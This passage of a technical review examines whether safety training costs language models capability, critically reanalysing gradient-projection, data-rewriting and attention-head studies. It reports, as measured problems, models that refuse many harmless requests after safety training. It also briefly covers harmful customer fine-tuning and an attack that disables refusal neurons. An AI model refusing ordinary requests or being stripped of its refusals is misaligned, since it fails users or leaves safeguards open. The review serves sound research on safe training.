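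All these figures come from models trained for capability first and safety afterwards. The safety stage included no mathematics or science to maintain the earlier skills, and DirectRefusal gave the model 1,000 examples of stopping after one line of thinking. The loss may therefore come from forgetting, as in the two-parameter example, rather than from a conflict between the two aims. DeepSeek's pipeline, which inspired the experiment, also ends with a stage for helpfulness and harmlessness, but that stage uses reinforcement learning and continues to train reasoning.

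Huang, Hu and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for reinforcement learning, and some evidence suggests they don't. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for safety slightly improved a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on AIME24, while SFT left it about the same. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a slight improvement means little, but a collapse like the one from DirectRefusal would have been obvious. *COSMO-RL* (2025), which trains safety and reasoning together in models that also read images, reports gains in both.

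### Joint training usually costs less

The most direct comparison of staged and joint training comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They trained a Llama 3 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. The model sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each safety or helpfulness prompt, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

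Staged and joint training on the same mix of datasets both raised harmlessness from 47% to above 97% in every run, but only staged training made the model less helpful. A judge preferred the model's answers 34% to 46% of the time after staged training and 53% to 54% of the time after joint training, compared with 50% for the starting model.

Training on helpfulness alone raised the preference rate to 68%, about 14 points higher than joint training did, though dilution may account for some of the gap. The joint runs therefore show a substantial tax relative to a model trained only to be helpful, although they show none relative to the starting model.

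In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) teach safety and general skills together in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The base model writes its own training documents for 185,000 prompts. Whether the prompt is a mathematics problem or a dangerous request, the document covers the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. Training on about 200 million tokens of this material cut the success rate of attacks on three Qwen models from 25–34% to 5–8%. Average scores on general benchmarks also rose, from 70.3 to 77.1 for the largest model and from 29.8 to 58.6 for the smallest.

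Those gains don't show that the safety data didn't reduce capability. They are measured against base models that had received no instruction training, and the new documents also taught those models to answer questions in a chat format. Measuring any capability lost to the safety data would require a second run with the same general prompts and no safety prompts.

Results are mixed on whether safety training during pretraining reduces capability. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds almost no loss on standard benchmarks, and slightly better results when the interventions start early. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) finds that a safety-pretrained model has lower general utility than one that received safety training at the end, though its safety holds up better under later fine-tuning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which uses rewards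 during pretraining, concludes that a developer who wants both quality and safety must reward both.

### Do safety gradients conflict with capability gradients?

If the two objectives interfere, it should be possible to find out where. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of safety, mathematics and code in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It split each block of the gradient into singular directions and measured how much of the block's squared length lay in the ten strongest. The share was 85% to 90% for safety and 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. The main safety directions from a single example also overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

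They conclude that safety depends on a few directions in the parameters, but the length and similarity of the training examples could produce the same pattern. On one example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are shorter and more alike than worked solutions, and the safety example in the paper's method is a six-word question with a nine-word refusal. Comparing refusals with equally short and repetitive answers about something harmless would show how much of the concentration in a few directions is due to safety.

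The evidence of conflict is weaker. During fine-tuning of the Llama model, the cosine between the safety gradient and the mathematics or code gradient fluctuated around zero and was often negative. Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as mostly negative and use it to explain why harmless fine-tuning erodes safety. But unrelated gradients would also often have a negative cosine by chance.

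The gradients from harmful fine-tuning data opposed the safety gradient strongly and consistently, so the measurement can detect a real conflict. It showed little conflict for mathematics and code. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the safety directions are randomly oriented and independent of the task's gradient, an assumption that excludes systematic conflict.

Training on mathematics and code can still damage safety through the curvature of the safety loss. These models had already undergone safety training, so they presumably started near a minimum of that loss, where the gradient is small and changes in the loss depend mainly on curvature.

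### A small group of attention heads

An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier words in the text. (Attention heads belong to the shared network and are unrelated to the task heads described earlier.) Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, attribute most of the capability loss to a small group of them. They give each head $h$ a conflict score

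$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos\big(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}}\big)}{2}\;\exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}-\tilde H_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The first factor is large when the head's safety and capability gradients point in opposite directions. The second compares how much the head matters for general knowledge with how much it matters for refusing. To find $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$, the researchers switch off each head, record how much accuracy and refusals change, and convert the changes to ranks between 0 and 1.

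They then trained adapters on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests, and varied only which heads were trainable. The table gives average scores on four capability tests and three sets of attacks, over three random seeds.

| Heads updated | Llama: capability | Llama: safety | Qwen: capability | Qwen: safety | Mistral: capability | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
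| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Quarter with highest conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Quarter with lowest conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

Training only the heads with the lowest scores preserved the most capability in all three models, so the score is informative. The claim about a small group of heads fits Qwen best, where training the high-conflict quarter lowered capability by 22 points and training a random quarter lowered it by 6. In Llama, those drops were 10 and 8 points, compared with 29 for training every head, so most of the damage came from updating so many heads at once. In Mistral, training the high-conflict quarter did more harm than training all the heads, so the losses from separate groups don't add up.

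Cai and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the score and the capability lost in safety training, but each correlation rests on only four groups of heads. Gradient conflict alone did not reliably predict the loss. The experiments covered only the query projections, the matrices that help determine where each head attends, and left out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters.

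### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They report that models trained for both often did worse than models trained for only one, and they interpret this as interference.

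Part of that result comes from how the tests divide the task. XSTest contains dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

| Reward model trained for | Should refuse | Should answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
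| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

Each specialist scores well on one half of the test because it prefers either refusals or answers almost regardless of the request. Only the jointly trained models can tell the two kinds of request apart to a useful degree. On other tests, joint training does seem to reduce accuracy. For instance, accuracy at preferring refusals of dangerous requests was 95.8% for the harmlessness specialists but 41.6% for the joint models.

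Tanwar and Atanasova then listed the neurons with the highest average activation in each specialist. Of the neurons on either list, about 50% were on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. This baseline is too low because both specialists started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron that is active on almost any text will appear on both lists whether or not it has anything to do with helpfulness or harm.

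Silencing the shared neurons in the joint models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Silencing the neurons found on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, although those groups were also smaller.

In another experiment, they copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the joint model. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of activations usually pushed the joint model's accuracy in opposite directions. Their agreement score was $-0.50$, on a scale from $-1$ (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the scores barely differed, at $-0.04$ for the shared neurons and 0.09 for random ones. This is moderately good evidence that the two aims compete for some of the same neurons when a small reward model scores refusals. A larger model might have enough capacity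 to separate the two aims.

### The training data as the cause

When every head was trainable in the attention-head experiments, Qwen's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 68.6% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.0% to 24.2%. In sample outputs that Cai and colleagues print, the damaged model gives just a number, without working, and one of those numbers is correct. The model seems to have lost its tendency to write out steps more than its knowledge, possibly because of the style of the safety data.

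*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation. Other models usually write the answers in safety datasets, so the text is unlike what the model being trained would produce. The researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to rewrite the answers in its own words, discarded failed rewrites and trained the model on the result. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of attacks.

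| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning performance lost with DirectRefusal, while the safety score stayed almost the same. Such a large recovery from a change in wording suggests that safety and reasoning don't inevitably compete for the same parameters.

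It is less clear which property of the wording matters. Rewriting DirectRefusal replaces a fixed one-line thought with more varied text, so length and variety changed along with familiarity. STAR-1 already contains careful reasoning, and rewriting it gained only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also show that models kept more accuracy when their answers to mathematics problems stayed close to the original model's, but this is almost inevitable, because a model that stops reasoning will write very different answers.

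One run raised safety to 98.7% with no tax on reasoning, which rose slightly to 59.2%. It used a small adapter, a fifth of the learning rate and the rewritten DirectRefusal data. The matching run on the original data left the three main safety scores unchanged, which suggests that it barely trained the model. The two runs therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from rewriting the data and how much from gentler training, but the first shows that a reasoning model can learn to refuse without losing accuracy on these tests.

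Huang, Lin and colleagues instead attribute the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the training prompts. The safe answer to a purely dangerous request is a refusal, which scores badly on helpfulness. Over 30% of their model's answers to such prompts received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't help. Training on these prompts rewards stock refusals and gives the model no examples of answers that are both safe and useful.

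MORA has a language model merge each pure safety prompt with a request of another kind. For example, a question about breaking into an account could become part of a request for help with recovering one's own. The model being trained then has to pick out the part it should help with. In joint training, replacing the pure safety prompts with 5,856 merged ones gave a harmlessness rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness rate of 79.1%. The competing method with the best average of the two had 94.0% and 70.1%. MORA also changes how the training pairs are selected, so the merged prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

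The data explanation is compatible with competition inside the network, since the data determine the gradients that reach each head and neuron. But it changes what a measured loss in capability means. The 39 points that the 7-billion-parameter model lost with DirectRefusal are stronger evidence of the effect of training on 1,000 copies of one thought than of any general incompatibility between reasoning and safety.

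### Capability training weakens safety

Reasoning training can also make a model less safe. In experiments by Huang, Hu and colleagues, it raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%, depending on the model. The models that gained more on GPQA also became more harmful, but three models trained on different data aren't enough to establish a rule.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on two harmless tasks, school mathematics and writing SQL database queries. The table shows the percentage of malicious requests that succeeded.

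| Model | Before | Mathematics, 5 passes | Mathematics, 20 passes | SQL, 5 passes | SQL, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 14.5 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 52.8 |

Another table in the same paper gives 21.8 for Qwen after five passes on SQL, so small differences deserve little weight. The steady rise with further training looks like ordinary forgetting, since nothing in the data trained the model to keep refusing. Mixing in a small set of safety examples helped only modestly, lowering the Llama model's rate after SQL training from 28.5% to 20.0% at five passes and from 45.0% to 38.5% at twenty.

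Earlier training may matter more. Zhao and colleagues report that their models kept most of their safety through later SFT on general data alone, and much of it through GRPO with no safety reward. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) finds that simply removing unsafe text from pretraining is counterproductive. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on a model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% on one that had seen only the safest text. The second model may have done worse because it had little basis for recognising dangers it had never read about. Adding unsafe material rewritten in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6%.

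### What the safety scores measure

Most of these safety scores measure how often a model doesn't comply with dangerous requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and some trained models come close to doing that. Xie and colleagues raised the average safety score of their reasoning model from 38.3% to between 88% and 98% with only ten training examples. The model answered every harmless question in XSTest before training, but only 30% to 52% of them after ten examples, and only half even after all 1,000 examples of DirectRefusal. Estimates of lost capability based only on mathematics and science scores leave out this loss of ordinary usefulness.

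Different safety tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. The model trained on the original R1-ACT data responded safely to 98.4% of attacks across three test sets, yet it gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the questions in a fourth test, BeaverTails. Some of those answers may be harmless by ordinary standards. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, a similar classifier labeled a correct answer about a Spanish swear word as hate speech, so the model would have received a better safety score if it had learned to withhold the word.

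Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies for *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Laboratories differ in the attacks they use, the number of attempts they allow and the judge that decides what is harmful, so a five-point capability loss in one paper may not bring the same safety as a five-point loss in another.

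Refusal is also only a small part of good conduct. Askell and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Their account of harmlessness includes recognising disguised harmful requests, avoiding discrimination and taking care with advice that could have serious consequences, and their account of honesty includes admitting uncertainty and describing one's own abilities accurately. These behaviours require knowledge and judgement, so training for them could plausibly improve capability, whereas training on stock refusals damages it.

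Training a model for several aims can improve some much more than others. When Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in stages, ordinary DPO raised its truthfulness score from 53.4% to 67.0% and its helpfulness rate from 50.0% to 70.9%. Its harmlessness rate, which they measured with dangerous requests, rose only from 46.7% to 52.7%.

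## Methods that keep safety and capability updates apart

Training only the attention heads where safety and capability conflict little, or rewriting the safety data, can reduce the damage that the two kinds of training do to each other. Before each step, other methods remove the part of one objective's gradient that would harm the other.

### Choosing which objective to protect

PCGrad projects both gradients when they conflict, while one-sided projection changes only one. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the protected objective and $g_o$ the gradient of the other. The method applies PCGrad's formula to $g_o$ alone:

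$$\tilde g_o = g_o - \frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_o,g_p\rangle\big)}{\|g_p\|^2}\,g_p$$

When the gradients conflict, $\tilde g_o$ is orthogonal to $g_p$, so a step along $\tilde g_o$ does not harm the protected objective to first order. The update then follows $\tilde g_o$ plus some multiple of $g_p$.

When the gradients conflict, a fraction $1-\cos^2\phi$ of the squared length of $g_o$ remains, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. This fraction is 97% at a cosine of $-0.16$, 50% at $-0.71$ and about 10% at $-0.95$.

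The unprotected objective can lose more than these shares suggest, because the update includes the full protected gradient. Suppose capability has the gradient $(1,0)$ and safety has $(-1,1)$, as in the comparison of MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad. Their cosine is $-0.71$.

| Rule | Update direction | Rate for capability | Rate for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Protect capability | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
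| Protect safety | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 2 |
| Project both | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

If we protect capability, safety stops improving. The half of the safety gradient that remains after projection would improve safety at a rate of 1, but the capability gradient worsens it at the same rate. If we protect safety, capability gets worse. For gradients of equal length and weight, the unprotected objective gets worse once the cosine falls below about $-0.62$. A plain sum of the same gradients would not make it worse. Choosing which gradient to project therefore means choosing which objective takes priority.

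### Safety first, during a customer's fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has good reason to prioritize safety, since a customer's data may contain harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) projects the gradient of the customer's task and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. Its safety loss uses KL divergence to measure how far the token probabilities of the model in training differ from those of the original model on a small, trusted set of safety examples.

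Tests of SafeGrad used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 customer examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. When 25% were harmful, a Gemma model fine-tuned in the ordinary way to classify film reviews gave harmful answers to 53.8% of dangerous prompts. Mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's data reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2%. Accuracy on the reviews was about 94% in all three cases.

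It's unclear how much of this the projection achieved. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data, $-0.05$ with 25% harmful data and $-0.16$ with only harmful data. At $-0.05$, projection removes only 0.25% of the squared length of the customer's gradient. The removed part could still matter for safety if the customer's gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. If it is 20 times as long, the removed part is as long as the safety gradient itself.

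But SafeGrad also differs from the mixing baseline in its safety loss. With 20% harmful data, mixing gave 32.7% harmful answers, SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on refusals gave 11.7%, and SafeGrad with the KL loss gave 4.4%. With only ten safety examples, the two losses differed much more, with 31.5% harmful answers for the ordinary loss and 4.6% for the KL loss.

The baseline and SafeGrad also weight the safety data differently. If the baseline simply adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 others, the safety examples make up about 9% of an average batch. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives its gradient the same weight as the customer's. A run with the same batches, loss and weights but no projection would isolate the projection's effect. Yi and colleagues describe this weighted sum without projection as the usual approach, but they don't include it in their comparisons.

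SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the KL loss needs a second copy of the model.

### Reasoning first, during safety training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, choose the opposite priority. They train reasoning models to be safe with GRPO and project the safety gradient $g_s$ so that it doesn't oppose the reasoning gradient $g_r$. Let $J_r$ be the average reasoning reward and $\beta_1$ the weight on reasoning. The per-step safety tax described earlier is then

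$$\Delta_t^{\text{tax}} = J_r(\theta_t-\eta_t\beta_1 g_r)-J_r(\theta_{t+1}) = -\eta_t\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+O(\eta_t^2)$$

Projection keeps the first-order term from being positive. For the whole run, they define the tax as any fall in $J_r$ from the starting model, and prove that after $T$ steps

$$\mathcal T_r \le \frac L2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_s+\beta_1 g_r\|^2$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of the reasoning objective. If reasoning stays level during a run in which reasoning training alone would have improved it, the per-step taxes can add up to a large loss while the run-long tax is zero.

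The published algorithm also weakens the protection. It draws a pool of reasoning problems, keeps those whose gradients oppose the safety gradient least, and protects only the average of those gradients. Suppose the safety step would improve five problems at a rate of 1 each and worsen five others at a rate of 3 each. The average over all ten is $-1$, which is a conflict. If the algorithm keeps five, it keeps the ones that benefit, finds no conflict and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. This selection preserves more of the safety gradient because it ignores the problems that most need protection.

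The experiments covered models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 671 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including versions trained without some of the components. The first two columns are safety scores, one for resisting attacks and one that combines safe answers with sound reasoning about the risk.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe reasoning | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
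|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50.2 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| No general reasoning data | 98.3 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| No projection | 98.9 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

The full method preserved the model's mathematical performance but didn't eliminate the safety tax, although the paper claims it did. After training, the model solved ten fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 programming problems. Projection accounts for a difference of two problems. It also coincides with a nine-point rise in safe reasoning, which is hard to explain because projection can only remove part of the safety gradient. Variation between training runs may be large enough to produce both differences.

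The model also became much more reluctant to answer harmless questions, so protecting the gradient for mathematics and code evidently doesn't preserve willingness to help. The version whose safety scores match those in the table refused an average of 48% of harmless prompts across three tests, compared with 5% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22%, but the share of attacks resisted fell to 96.5%.

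The largest model, the full DeepSeek-R1, reasoned correctly about the risk on 73% of dangerous prompts, up from 38%. Its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The experiment without projection used only the 7-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown how much projection helps at the larger scale.

### A random choice

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) give neither objective fixed priority. When the gradients conflict, they randomly choose one to project and leave the other unchanged. Their main aim is to stop an attacker from disabling a model's refusals by switching off a few neurons. During training, they repeatedly find the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predict whether a prompt is harmful, switch them off and train the model to refuse without them.

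On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the success rate of the neuron attack from 89% to 4%, while accuracy on film reviews fell only from 93% to 92%. Experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The table compares ways of combining the gradients on the Llama model.

| Combination | Accuracy on reviews (%) | Neuron attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 59 | 80 |
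| Project both | 66 | 22 |
| Project one at random | 92 | 4 |

These figures look like strong evidence for random projection, but the arithmetic makes them puzzling. Let hats mark projected gradients. The average of the two possible random updates is

$$\tfrac12\big[(\hat g_u+g_s)+(g_u+\hat g_s)\big]=\tfrac12\big[(g_u+g_s)+(\hat g_u+\hat g_s)\big]$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient for the user's task. On average, then, random projection takes a step exactly halfway between the plain sum and projecting both. Over many small steps the randomness should largely average out, so we would expect the three methods to perform similarly. Instead, the midpoint gets 92% while its two neighbours do little better than guessing on a task with two classes.

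Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Gao and colleagues average their results over ten random seeds. The safety loss may have been too strong, or the other two versions may have been unstable. If so, a smaller weight on safety might have made the plain sum work. They tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, but only with random projection.

### Protecting a whole subspace

A single gradient is a narrow summary of everything a model can do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, adapt a technique for learning tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful answers. It turns these into perpendicular vectors of length one, the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes both directions from the safety gradient:

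$$\tilde g_s=g_s-U(U^\top g_s)$$

Unlike one-sided projection, this projection also removes components that would have helped the protected objectives. The result is the steepest direction for safety among those that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. The algorithm recomputes $U$ every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 steps during DPO.

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT and then DPO, the projection raised the instruction-following score from 51.9 to 64.0, close to the model's 64.3 before safety training. Resistance to attacks stayed about the same, at 97.1 with the projection and 95.5 without it.

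The paper's headline average makes the benefit of projection look broader than it is. It averages percentage changes from the starting model over ten benchmarks, and projection raises it from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that gain come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The starting model scored only 3.3% on SimpleQA, so a small absolute change becomes a large relative one.

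*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) protects each layer's outputs instead of a loss. Let the columns of $K$ be a layer's inputs for each token in 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code. A change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights with $\Delta K=0$ leaves the layer's outputs for those inputs the same.

To find such changes, their method (NSPO) uses the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. It then multiplies every safety gradient on the right by $\hat U\hat U^\top$. Apart from scaling, $KK^\top$ is the input covariance that KFAC and De-bias and Feature-Whiten also use. Those methods shrink the update along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, while NSPO removes it entirely along those directions.

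If every trainable layer satisfied $\Delta K=0$ exactly, the protection would hold for steps of any size. The first layer's outputs would not change, so the second would receive the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. NSPO therefore computes its directions only once, before training.

In practice, 1,000 prompts contain many more tokens than a layer has inputs, and few directions go completely unused. The threshold makes the protection approximate. If $\Delta$ uses only the kept directions, the squared changes in the layer's outputs sum to at most $0.0005\,\|\Delta\|^2$ over all the general tokens. This limit is tight, but it applies only to the sampled text.

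Their other theorem shows that some small step along the projected gradient doesn't worsen safety, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum rate of improvement. If dangerous requests and general text use the same input directions, the projection removes most of the safety gradient. Using 2,000 general samples instead of 500 preserved capability better but made the model less safe.

NSPO reduced the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.8% to 0.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores for mathematics, code and knowledge changed by little more than a point, but the Llama model's win rate on instruction following fell by three points. None of the 14 benchmarks tests harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a rise in needless refusals could have gone unnoticed.

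### Where the guarantees can fail

A gradient from a small batch is a poor guide to what needs protection. Suppose the true reasoning gradient has length 1, and the noise in its estimate has a squared length of 4 and is unrelated to the safety gradient. The estimate then has a squared length of 5, so projecting the safety gradient against it removes only a fifth of the conflict with the true gradient. The cosine with the estimate would still be exactly zero after each projection, so plotting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

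The optimizer can also undo the projection. Suppose the protected gradient is $(1,2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2,-1)$, at right angles to it. Adam's first step gives every coordinate about the same size, which turns the projected gradient into roughly $(1,-1)$. Its inner product with $(1,2)$ is $-1$, so the step harms the protected objective. SafeGrad's experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, although its algorithm describes a plain gradient step. The same rescaling can break NSPO's condition $\Delta K=0$ unless the optimizer projects the final update.

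Small steps alone don't make the SAVeR² bound useful. As a rough illustration, if an Adam-like optimizer moves each of 7 billion parameters by the full learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for 160 steps, the squared step lengths add up to 28 and the bound is $14L$. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.07. Real updates may be much smaller, but nobody has measured $L$ for these models. The smoothness assumption also covers only the average reward on the training distribution, not every skill a user might want to keep.

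One-sided projection also does little to prevent harm caused by curvature. It would hardly have changed the updates in the staged GRPO experiment by Ding and colleagues, where mathematics performance fell even though the full gradients barely conflicted.

Protected directions also become outdated during training, so most of their benefit can depend on recomputing them. In the experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen model's instruction-following score after SFT was 57.3 without projection, 58.0 when they computed their two directions only once, and 63.0 when they recomputed them every 30 steps.

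A small set of examples can protect performance outside its own subject, though it isn't clear why. Using 200 school mathematics problems as the only reference data preserved the SimpleQA score almost as well as the truthfulness data did, at 3.4%. The projection may preserve a general tendency to give definite answers rather than separate stores of knowledge. If so, 200 examples may be enough to preserve that tendency but far too few to preserve rarer skills.

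### Comparison with data mixing and weighted sums

None of the five papers compares its method with a weighted sum of the safety and capability objectives whose weights were tuned. The closest comparisons use only one data mixture or one set of weights.

| Method | Protects | Parameters (billions) | Nearest simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Safety | 4–8 | 100 safety examples mixed into 1,000 others |
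| SAVeR² | Reasoning | 1.5–671 | Joint training without projection, at 7 billion |
| NeuronGuard | Either, at random | 7–8 | Plain sum with equal weights |
| OGPSA | Helpfulness and truthfulness | 0.5–8 | 10,000 general and 10,000 safety examples |
| NSPO | Layer outputs on general text | 7–8 | DPO on equal parts helpfulness and safety data |

Some of these baselines are weak. In the OGPSA experiment, the general examples were much longer than the safety examples and made up about 84% of the training tokens, so it isn't surprising that the mixture left the model less safe than safety training alone did. The mixture also lowered instruction following from 57.3 to 53.4, which suggests that the general answers were poor training material. A mixture with fewer, higher-quality general examples might have done much better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave stronger baselines with equal compute to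 future work.

The NSPO comparison changes the training algorithm along with the data, since the mixed baseline uses DPO and NSPO uses reinforcement learning. A closer comparison is with GRPO itself, which usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, GRPO made the models safe but less capable. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the models kept their capability but were much less safe. Niu and colleagues show no results for weights in between, such as the 0.001 used in SAVeR². Testing weights between 0 and 0.1 would show whether projection reaches combinations of safety and capability that a well-chosen penalty can't.
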